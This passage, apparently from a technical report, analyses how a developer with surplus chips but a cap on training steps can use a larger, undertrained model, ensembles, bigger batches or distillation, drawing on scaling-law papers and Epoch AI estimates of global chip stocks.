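A harsher test by Schaeffer and colleagues gives the same pattern. They distorted the Chinchilla data by shifting every model's parameter count up or down by as much as about 40 million, nearly the size of the smallest model. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, which puts the tenfold gain between about 5 and 8 and the limit from 15 to over 3,000.

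Across all these fits, doubling the model size on the same tokens raises the effective compute of a compute-optimal run by a factor of 1.8 to 2. Making the model ten times larger raises it by a factor of roughly 4 to 8. Beyond tenfold, the estimates depend so heavily on the form of the scaling law that a developer would need new experiments at those sizes before committing chips.

### Uncertainty about the optimum

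Estimating the penalty also requires knowing the optimal size. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A model trained on 5 tokens per parameter isn't oversized if the best ratio is 4, but if the best ratio is 40, it is 2.8 times too large and needs about 1.5 times as much compute as an optimally sized model to reach the same loss.

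Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that better training text favours fewer tokens per parameter, which means a larger model for the same compute. But Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size grow more slowly at high compute than a straight power law predicts, and thought they might still be overestimating the best size for large runs.

The estimated optimum also depends on the method used to find it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting parabolas to equal-compute curves gives a biased answer even on perfect data, because the true curves are lopsided when α and β differ. With the original Chinchilla exponents and models ranging from one sixteenth to 16 times the best size, the error is only 4.1%, but it can be much larger with real data. On the runs Meta published for its Llama 3 models, fitting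 parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than fitting the full loss law did.

Even that mistake wasted fairly little compute. Czech and colleagues define deadweight compute loss as the compute a run could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split between model size and tokens. In a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, using 60% too many tokens and a correspondingly smaller model wasted 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. For a model 1.6 times too small, the first formula in this section gives 7.5%.

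### Starting from an overtrained model

Many developers deliberately train on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Their models are smaller than the compute-optimal size, so the parameter term in the loss is too large relative to the token term. For these models, spending extra compute on parameters lowers the loss more than spending it on tokens, and brings the run closer to the optimum.

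A run with 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual ratio, trains a model about half the optimal size for its compute. It uses about 1.17 times the compute an optimal run would need to reach the same loss. The table shows the effect of keeping this run's tokens fixed and putting all extra compute into parameters, again using the corrected Chinchilla law.

| Compute and parameters | Tokens per parameter | Effective compute |
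|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 80 | 1.0 times |
| 2 times | 40 | 2.3 times |
| 4 times | 20 | 4.7 times |
| 8 times | 10 | 9.0 times |
| 16 times | 5 | 16 times |
| 64 times | 1.25 | 40 times |

Up to the optimum, effective compute grows faster than actual compute. After that, each additional chip adds less effective compute, but the earlier gains are large enough that the run with 16 times the compute is still as efficient as the original. The ratios here are based on effective tokens. A run that processes 80 tokens per parameter at its critical batch size has only 40 effective tokens per parameter, so it has less room to grow.

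It is less clear how many developers have this slack. According to Czech and colleagues, small and medium-sized production models are typically overtrained on purpose, while the largest models in frontier families are often close to compute-optimal. Those largest runs are also the most likely to have more chips than they can use.

Llama 3 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which works out to 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. If 20 is the right ratio, the model had a little room to grow. If the batch was also small enough to be efficient, doubling the number of parameters and training on the same text would have raised effective compute by a factor of 2.1, and quadrupling the number would have raised it by a factor of 4.

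## What experiments with limited data and abundant compute show

The estimates of how much a larger model lowers the loss on a fixed number of tokens come from fitted laws, and they disagree widely beyond a tenfold increase in model size. Several groups have run experiments in a similar setting, fixing the amount of text, increasing compute, and measuring how far the loss falls. But they are preparing for a shortage of text rather than of training steps, so they train their models on the same text many times.

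### Larger models on a fixed amount of text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 million tokens of web text. The largest had seven parameters per token, while a compute-optimal model has one for every 20 tokens.

With ordinary settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. After enough passes over the text, the models overfitted, memorising the text while their loss on unseen text rose. Even with the best number of passes for each size, making the model about ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

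Stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which discourages memorising. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for the two largest models was 3.2. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, every larger model did better, and the losses followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. The exponent is about three times the one in the corrected Chinchilla law, so extra parameters help quickly and then run out. At 1.4 billion parameters the formula gives 3.47, and an infinitely large model would be less than 0.04 better. Four sizes are a thin basis for three fitted constants, although the estimated limit moved by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds.

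Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, measured how this limit depends on the amount of text. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens, again with heavy weight decay. From a fit to the results, they estimate that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.31 with 100 million tokens and 3.06 with 200 million. Their largest model reached 3.35 on 100 million tokens, so unlimited parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.04, while doubling the text lowers the limit by 0.25.

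Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts a large model more than a small one, which the additive Chinchilla law can't represent. They use a law in which the model-size and data terms interact, much like Videau and colleagues' law. When they predicted the 400-million-token runs from the smaller runs, their law had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the additive law. This gives some support to the more pessimistic estimates of what a very large, undertrained model can gain.

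When the amount of text is fixed, a developer can spend compute on more parameters or on more passes over the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly by training three models, each with 500 million tokens of text and about 2 × 10^19 operations.

| Parameters | Passes over the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
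| 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The largest model clearly performed best, and at equal batch sizes it would also need only 30% as many steps as the smallest, which helps a developer who is short of steps. But this advantage depends on the training settings. Stronger weight decay cut the study's measure of overfitting by about 70%, which made extra passes less harmful. At 3 × 10^19 operations, a 2.5-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay and four passes reached a perplexity of 16.63, better than the 18.16 of a 5-billion-parameter model with ordinary weight decay and two passes.

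### A law in which a model can be too large

Under the Chinchilla law, adding parameters always lowers the loss, even if only slightly. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law in which it can raise the loss. With D as the tokens processed and U as the unique tokens among them, it is

L = E + (L0 − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c · N^γ/U^δ

L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which for text is the logarithm of the number of possible tokens. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L0. When h is small, the formula is close to the Chinchilla law plus an overfitting term that grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique text.

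The best model size for a given text follows from setting the slope of h with respect to N to zero:

N^(α+γ) = (α · a · U^δ)/(γ · c)

Beyond this size, overfitting adds more to the loss than the extra parameters remove. D doesn't appear in the formula, so the turning point would move only with more unique text, not with more passes or more compute.

Bryant and Liu saw this reversal in small networks that classify handwritten digits. With all 60,000 training images, the best network had around 250,000 parameters, and larger ones did worse. They also refitted their law to five published collections of language-model runs and used it to predict the loss of the runs that used the most compute. On the original Chinchilla data, their typical error was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla law. But their law has eight adjustable constants and an upper bound on the loss, so the better predictions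 aren't strong evidence that large language models get worse with size.

Their fits also assume one fixed training recipe. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the loss rose as models grew from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters under the standard recipe, but fell over the same range once they tuned the weight decay. The turning point may therefore be due more to weak regularization (too little protection against overfitting) than to model size.

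Bryant and Liu's law includes an overfitting term even when a run uses each text only once. Lovelace and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and is zero when there are none. Their version seems more plausible for fresh text, because a model that trains on each passage only once can't lower its training loss by memorising it.

The turning point is probably far away. Under the standard recipe, Kim and colleagues' models started getting worse with size somewhere between three and seven parameters per unique token. The 100-day run with a doubled model has 0.1 parameters per unique token. If this ratio determines the turning point, the model would need more than 50 trillion parameters to reach it.

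### Ensembles as a use for extra chips

A developer can also use extra chips to train an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each model starts from different random initial weights and is trained on the text in a different order. The models train at the same time without communicating, so training two uses twice as many chips without a larger batch, more steps or a finer division of each step. In the 100-day example, the second 12,000 chips could train another 860-billion-parameter model alongside the first.

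Kim and colleagues found that as models are added to an ensemble, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it could reach shrinks roughly as one over the number of models. Two models therefore give about half of the possible gain, and four give about three quarters. One 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.57, and an unlimited ensemble of them would reach about 3.34. Three models were enough to beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One proposed explanation is that separately trained models learn different useful features of the same data.

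The fits give a loss of about 3.46 for an ensemble of two 300-million-parameter models and 3.51 for one 600-million-parameter model. Both options have the same total number of parameters, but the ensemble used twice the compute because its members made 16 passes over the text and the larger model made eight. Each member also took twice as many steps as the larger model. The best settings for large ensembles used even more passes. A developer who can't run more steps would probably see a smaller advantage from ensembling.

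Kim and colleagues expressed the gains in terms of data by calculating how much more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Best trained models | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model, tuned weight decay | 2.09 times (1.4 billion parameters) | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble | 3.75 times (five models of 1.4 billion) | 5.17 times |

The first column is much more reliable than the second. The ensemble's limit comes from two extrapolations, first to infinitely many members at each member size, then from those results to infinitely large members.

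The group also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size. It reached a loss of 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32, so a model one eighth the ensemble's size kept most of the gain.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison at equal compute. It fitted a law for dividing compute among model size, passes over the data and ensemble members, using 25 to 400 million tokens of text. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe with fixed settings and a single model reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations, and its loss rose with more compute. Tuned settings and an ensemble reached 3.27 with the same 10^19 operations and under 3.20 with ten times as many. Tuning the settings without ensembling also helped, but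 the loss of those single models eventually rose too, at a higher compute budget than with the earlier recipe.

On their fit, an ensemble becomes worthwhile when compute exceeds about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens in the training text. This threshold is 2 × 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens, thousands of times what a compute-optimal run on that much text would use. For the 17 trillion tokens of the 100-day run, it would be about 2 × 10^29 operations, over 2,000 times what that run uses.

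This extrapolates the amount of text by a factor of more than 40,000, so the number means little. It does suggest that ensembles help mainly when text is extremely scarce, and that a developer with only twice the usual chips should try a larger model first. However, Baron and colleagues let the number of passes vary freely. A cap on steps would prevent that and could make ensembles worthwhile sooner.

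### When fewer chips do better

Larger models and ensembles can use more chips without a larger batch. Min studied the effect of enlarging the batch instead, when training repeats the text. The study covered models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters and text pools of 0.333, 1 and 3 billion tokens. On the 1-billion-token pool, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size.

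| Model | Loss with 64 sequences per batch | Loss with 512 sequences per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million parameters | 3.332 | 3.416 |
| 474 million parameters | 3.093 | 3.136 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.977 | 3.124 |

A sequence is 4,096 tokens, so the best batch held about 260,000 tokens. Both larger and smaller batches did worse. The differences are much too large to be due to chance, since training on three separately drawn pools changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss by only a few thousandths.

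Overfitting explains most of the penalty for large batches. Late in training, the run with 512-sequence batches had a lower training loss than the run with 64-sequence batches, but a higher loss on unseen text. The noise in small batches seems to make memorising harder. But the run with 16-sequence batches also overfitted, apparently because it made so many updates.

The 64-sequence run gave the better result but took far more steps. It was best after 20 passes, or about 76,000 steps, while the 512-sequence run was best after eight passes, or 3,800 steps. Min therefore treats chips and time as separate budgets. If each chip handles a fixed share of the batch, a larger batch uses more chips per step but processes more text before the deadline.

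As noted earlier, 16 GPUs with a small batch trained a better model than 64 with a larger one once the deadline allowed 32,000 steps. The other 48 GPUs could have run without lengthening training, but using them to enlarge the batch would have made the model worse.

Some of the penalty is avoidable. Min rearranged the documents into new sequences on every pass, used one table of weights for both reading and predicting tokens, and applied weight decay to that table. The loss fell to 2.946 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.030 with batches of 512, which cut the gap between them from 0.147 to 0.084. Min also tried having each group of chips take 32 small-batch steps separately before combining the results. This improved scores on question-answering tests but didn't consistently lower the loss.

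Adding chips can also shorten each step without changing the batch size. In Min's simulation of H100 clusters, a 70-billion-parameter model runs 3.75 times faster on eight times as many GPUs, but splitting it across still more GPUs doesn't make it any faster. If real clusters behave this way, then up to that limit, when training repeats text, it is better to use extra chips to run more steps than to process an oversized batch.

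### Why a step-limited run is different

In the 100-day run, a larger batch contains text the model has never seen rather than more of the same billion tokens. If the learning rate is well tuned, enlarging the batch should help, though by less and less, rather than hurt as it did in Min's experiments. The 16-GPU result is therefore not a good reason to leave chips idle when fresh text is available.

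The heavy weight decay doesn't transfer to single-pass training either. Lovelace and colleagues found that their strong setting raised the loss at every compute budget when models read the text only once. Heavy weight decay helps prevent overfitting to repeated text, which isn't a problem in a single-pass run.

The limits on performance also have different causes. Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues chose the number of passes freely, so their models stopped improving for lack of new text. A step-limited run stops improving because it can't process enough text in time, even if plenty is left. In both cases, adding parameters to a model with a fixed supply of training tokens brings diminishing returns. But the repeated-text experiments don't show how quickly those returns diminish on fresh text, since each extra pass changes both how much the model learns and how much it overfits.

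### When text runs out before batch size matters

If a training run has time for S steps before the deadline and never repeats text, a batch size of B tokens requires BS unique tokens. With U unique tokens available, the largest possible batch is U/S tokens. If U/S is smaller than the critical batch size, the developer runs out of unique text before increasing the batch size becomes inefficient.

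The 100-day run has 4.3 million steps, so the text it would need depends on which estimate of the critical batch size is right.

| Critical batch size | Unique text needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 4 million tokens (the example's assumption) | 17 trillion tokens |
| 17 million tokens (Merrill and colleagues' plateau) | 73 trillion tokens |
| Growing by Bergsma and colleagues' law | About 6,000 trillion tokens |

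Llama 3 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a developer could plausibly find enough text for the first case. The second case needs almost five times as much. In the third case, the developer would run out of text long before batch size became a problem.

Repeating text a few times eases this limit. Min cites work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about four passes, and adds that the number of passes depends on the batch size. If four passes work that well, 20 trillion unique tokens could replace almost 80 trillion, which is enough for the second case but not the third.

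Text is likely to become the tighter limit. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows 3% a year while training compute grows fourfold each year. The amount of text a compute-optimal run needs grows with the square root of compute, so it would double every year. Baron and colleagues cite a 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that training datasets would match the stock of public human-written text in 2026.

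A shortage of text favours a larger model over a larger batch, because doubling the batch at a fixed number of steps takes twice as much text, while doubling the model takes no extra text. The developer could repeat text instead, but at a fixed batch size, each extra pass adds steps and makes the run longer. Min extrapolated from the small runs and estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens would do best with 214 passes over the text. At Min's projected 2.1 seconds per step, that would take 22.6 years. The estimate is only illustrative and extrapolates to more than 3,000 times as much text as the small runs used, but at the same pace, a 100-day run would finish fewer than three passes.

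## Which abilities suffer, and what the larger model costs to run

The loss averages over every kind of text, so two models with the same loss can be good at different things. A developer who chooses a larger, undertrained model needs to know which abilities will lag. After training, the larger model also costs more per token to run.

### Facts and code

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. They measured the loss on the correct answers to 19 test sets, some of factual questions and others of computer code. At equal compute, the best model for factual questions was larger than the best model for general text, and the best model for code was smaller. They first saw this pattern on about half of the test sets, and it held on the rest.

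Their training text was 58% factual documents and 20% code, and this imbalance might have caused the difference. To check, they varied the mix at the smallest compute level and trained 16 models on each version. Adding code raised the best model size for code, but factual questions still needed more parameters when the two kinds of text had equal shares. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

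The effect is fairly small. At the smallest compute level, the best model size for web text was over 30% larger than the best size for code, and at the three largest levels the gap was still over 10%. With a 30% gap, a model twice the best size for web text is 2.6 times the best size for code. If both follow the corrected Chinchilla exponents, that model uses 1.19 times the compute that a model of the best size would need to reach the same loss on web text, and 1.38 times for code. With a 10% gap, the figure for code is 1.24.

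An 8-billion-parameter model at the largest compute level gets about 8 tokens per parameter, close to the 10 in the 100-day run with a doubled model. If that run's model were ten times larger instead of twice, it would get only 2 tokens per parameter, so these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

### When reasoning gets worse

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that extra parameters can reduce reasoning ability. They trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active for each token. Adding experts lowered the training loss and improved scores on trivia questions. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter and then fell as the models grew. Scores on programming tests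 reversed in a similar way among models with many active parameters.

The drop in maths remained with twice as many layers, after further training by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers), and when the most common of 128 answers was used. It also remained when the training data most similar to GSM8K was removed, although this somewhat changed the pattern after reinforcement learning. *Mixture of Parrots*, a 2024 paper, had already found that extra experts improve memorisation more than reasoning.

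Some of these models had very little training text for their total size. A model with a width of 2,048 and 128 experts has about 52 billion parameters, and it had only 2.4 training tokens for each. With two experts active, however, it had over 100 tokens per active parameter, and even the widest models with 16 active experts had nearly 20. The experiments therefore mostly test the effect of adding inactive experts, which don't occupy many chips.

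More active parameters had the opposite effect, with models that used more experts per token doing better at maths at the same training loss. Doubling the size of a dense model doubles both its total and active parameters. Nakamura and colleagues didn't test which effect is larger when there is also too little training text per active parameter.

One of their results also makes it doubtful that the amount of text is the whole problem. They trained a model with 16 experts on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion:

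| Test | 125 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 27.9% | 53.5% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 31.8% | 36.3% |
| GSM-Plus (harder variants of GSM8K) | 18.8% | 21.4% |

Eight times as much text improved performance on trivia far more than on maths. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good maths text, since most of the larger collection was general web text.

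If the kind of text matters this much, a developer who can't process more tokens could train on a larger share of maths and code. Roberts and colleagues found that increasing the share of code in their smallest runs lowered the loss on code more than moving up to the next compute level did. It also raised the best model size for code, which suits an oversized model, but it increased the loss on factual questions.

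### Whether overtrained models are harder to fine-tune

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on a narrower task such as following instructions. If long training makes fine-tuning harder, a larger model trained on fewer tokens per parameter might have an advantage that its loss doesn't measure.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving as training continued, but after fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. The paper attributes this to the weights becoming more fragile, since adding the same amount of random noise to small models did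 more damage to those that had trained for longer.

The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 per parameter. The 100-day run uses 20 tokens per parameter before the developer enlarges the model, so there is no sign that lowering the ratio to 10 would make fine-tuning easier.

The falling learning rate late in training may contribute more to this fragility than the number of tokens does. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured sharpness, which is how much a model's predictions change when its weights move slightly. In two models that kept a constant learning rate for most of training, sharpness stayed flat until the rate started to fall, then rose steeply. From that point, one of them, SmolLM3-3B, also lost more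 of its general ability when fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. Token count probably still has some effect, since Springer and colleagues' small models all ended with a learning rate of zero and were still more fragile after more tokens.

Other remedies cost less than a larger model. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant until the end of pre-training. Compared with the best model trained with a falling rate, their 8-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.127 higher before fine-tuning but scored 1.1 points higher afterwards. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the gain was 0.7 points. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay in the main training run also led to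 better results after fine-tuning.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B on 4 trillion tokens in the ordinary way, then on 50 billion more with an optimizer that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. The model then lost 31% less of its general ability when they fine-tuned it on maths, and 40% less when they compressed its weights to 4 bits. This optimizer computes two gradients in sequence at every step, so using it for a whole run would be too slow for a developer who is short of steps. Using it only at the end adds little time.

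### The cost of each token

Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A dense model with ten times the parameters therefore takes about ten times as much computation per token. The 860-billion-parameter model takes 1.7 × 10^12 operations per token, and one ten times larger takes 1.7 × 10^13.

The larger model also needs more memory. At one byte per parameter, the smaller model needs at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the larger one needs 108. The chips also have to read every active parameter from memory to write a token, so developers serve many users at once and use each read to produce a token for every one of them. A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but not memory, since the chips have to hold all of its experts.

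The chips also store intermediate results for the earlier tokens in each conversation. In a standard design, this storage is proportional to depth times width. A model with ten times the parameters and the same depth is 3.2 times wider, so it needs only about 3.2 times the storage per conversation.

A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so it can make more attempts at a problem with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with equal compute. Each model also had the same compute for answering, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model making about 27 attempts solved 49.9% of the problems, while a compute-optimal model with 455 million parameters making about two attempts solved 27.3%.

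The smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. Heavily overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning, although the best amount of overtraining was then somewhat lower. On science questions, the best overtrained model solved 56.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 29.0% for the best compute-optimal model. All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters. The scoring also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among many wrong ones, so it suits maths and code with automatic checks better than open-ended questions.

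### Lifetime compute in the 100-day example

Training takes 6ND operations, and serving T tokens takes about 2NT. Serving therefore takes more operations than training once T exceeds three times the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model. For the 100-day run, the threshold is 52 trillion served tokens.

A fair comparison of lifetime costs needs two models with the same loss. Doubling the model to 1.72 trillion parameters gives a reducible loss of 0.0654. The original model has a parameter term of 0.0341, so to match that loss, its token term would have to fall from 0.0386 to 0.0313. That takes 15.3 trillion effective tokens instead of 8.6 trillion. With the number of steps capped, the developer can only get the extra tokens from a larger batch, and its size depends on how the critical batch size behaves.

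| | Doubled model | Original model, growing critical size | Original model, fixed critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 11 million | 31 million |
| Tokens processed in training | 17 trillion | 47 trillion | 134 trillion |
| Chips needed for 100 days | 24,000 | 33,000 | 93,000 |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^26 |
| Compute to serve 100 trillion tokens | 3.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
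| Total | 5.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 8.6 × 10^26 |

The smaller model becomes cheaper overall after serving 39 trillion tokens if the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens, or about 300 trillion if the critical batch size is fixed. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would take 13 months to reach 39 trillion and eight years to reach 300 trillion.

Counting operations understates the cost of serving a model, because chips spend more of their time waiting for memory when generating text than during training. The smaller model would therefore pay off sooner than these figures suggest. But it needs three to nine times as much training text as Llama 3 405B used, so a developer may not have enough text to train it.

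### Distilling the larger model

A developer can also use the large model to train a smaller one, and serve the smaller one to users. In this method, called distillation, the small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the large model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token, instead of learning only from the token that came next in the training text.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied distillation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that a teacher's size and training tokens affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so an undertrained teacher should work as well as a compute-optimal one with the same loss. But if the teacher is too much better than the student, the student can't match it well and may end up worse than it would with a weaker teacher.

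Kim and colleagues trained a student model on text from an ensemble, and it kept most of the ensemble's advantage. This is encouraging, but the student was as large as each of its teachers, and text was very scarce.

The cost of distillation, leaving out the teacher's own training, is roughly

6 × student parameters × tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × tokens

Suppose the 1.72-trillion-parameter model is distilled into a student one tenth its size, using as many tokens as the teacher was trained on. Running the teacher on those tokens takes one third of its training compute and training the student takes one tenth, so distillation adds 43% to the teacher's training compute, or 7.7 × 10^25 operations. Serving the student instead of the teacher takes 3.1 × 10^12 fewer operations per token, so the savings offset the compute used for distillation after about 25 trillion tokens.

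The student would probably lose some of the teacher's ability. By the corrected Chinchilla law, a model of its size would reach a loss of 1.915 with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, versus 1.883 for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can beat ordinary training when the student has limited text or compute, but that ordinary training catches up once the student has enough. Larger students need more before this happens. A student with 172 billion parameters is far outside the range of sizes they tested, so it isn't clear how much of the gap distillation would close.

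They also found that if a developer wants only one student and has no other use for the teacher, ordinary training gives a lower loss for the same total compute. When they counted the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, and at larger compute budgets it was better to overtrain the teacher. An oversized, undertrained teacher uses compute less efficiently. That matters less to a developer with surplus chips, who is short of time rather than compute.

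Distillation adds another 100 days if the student trains on all 17 trillion tokens at the same batch size and step time. A shallower student could take less time per step. Training on only a quarter of the tokens would take 25 days and about 11% of the teacher's training compute, but the student would learn less.

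## What the larger-model option does to the gain from pooling compute

The 100-day developer only doubled its chips, but a government project, a merger or an agreement between companies could put far more chips into a single training run. The gain from pooling depends on how soon increasing the batch size stops helping, because any chips added after that point have to be used to train a larger model.

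### How large a pool could be

The research institute Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). According to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a chip that does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100e. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these operations per second. At 40% of that rate, it completes 6.2 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.

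Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. With a six-month delay, the figure would be 12 million.

More recent growth rates allow a rough update. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a data page from November 2026, estimates growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, which would bring 16 million to about 42 million by the end of 2026. Sales figures also imply a large increase. The stock tripled in 2025, so sales that year came to about 13 million H100e. Quarterly sales have since grown about 2.5 times a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). At that rate, manufacturers would sell about 33 million more in 2026, bringing total sales to 53 million.

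xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. Larger runs may well exist, because developers have published little about their closed models since early 2025. The table compares Grok 4's total with the number of operations several sets of chips could perform in a 90-day run at 40% utilization.

| Chips | H100e | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
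|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, the largest single data centre | 1.5 million | 9 × 10^27 | 18 |
| All of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.1 × 10^28 | 21 |
| All operating chips, end of 2025 | 16 million | 1.0 × 10^29 | 200 |
| All operating chips, end of 2026 (extrapolated) | 42 million | 2.6 × 10^29 | 520 |

Most of the 200-fold increase doesn't require a merger. OpenAI could have trained a model with 21 times Grok 4's compute by putting its whole fleet on one run, and adding everyone else's chips would have multiplied that by about nine. Developers don't devote all their chips to one run because they need most of them for experiments and for serving users.

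An older estimate gives a similar total. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could train by the end of 2027 if it spent the same share of its economy on AI as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. That share, 0.8%, is $244 billion a year. The estimate assumes three years of spending, 80% of it on hardware, and chips that do 30% more per dollar each year. A 100-day training run at 40% utilization would then perform 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

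They also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to get 27 million H100e, which they calculated would do 3 × 10^29 operations. At 40% utilization, that many H100e would do only 1.9 × 10^29 in 100 days, close to the article's headline figure of 2 × 10^29.

Chip sales seem to have exceeded that forecast. By Epoch AI's count, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that share applies to the extrapolated 42 million, the country already has about 30 million H100e, a year earlier than Berg and Ho expected a national project to reach 27 million. Pooling alone would add less than these totals suggest. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the country's chips under one organisation would give the largest project only four or five times as much compute.

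### Three values for a hundredfold pool

Suppose a developer can train a compute-optimal model with 10^27 operations, about twice as many as Grok 4 took. That takes 160,000 H100e for 90 days. A pool of 16 million H100e could do a hundred times as many operations in the same time, or 10^29.

If the batch size can keep growing without wasting tokens, a developer with 100 times the compute can scale up parameters and tokens together, and effective compute also grows 100 times. If the batch size is already at its limit, all of the extra compute goes into parameters. A model with 100 times the parameters and the same tokens has only about 19 times the effective compute of the original run, according to the effective-compute formula from the corrected Chinchilla law.

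In an intermediate case, the batch size limit takes effect after the first tenfold increase in compute. The developer uses the first factor of ten in the usual way, for a gain of 10 times, and the second to add parameters alone, for a gain of 6.4 times. The total gain from pooling is then 10 × 6.4, or 64 times. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter until the limit takes effect.

| When the batch limit binds | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Value of the pool |
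|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 29 trillion | 580 trillion | 20 | 100 times |
| After the first tenfold | 91 trillion | 180 trillion | 2 | 64 times |
| At once | 290 trillion | 58 trillion | 0.2 | 19 times |

A little room for the batch to grow greatly increases the gain from pooling. If the batch can triple before reaching the limit, pooling yields a 37-fold gain, compared with 19-fold if it can't grow at all. If it can grow thirtyfold, the gain is 89-fold, and removing the limit would add little.

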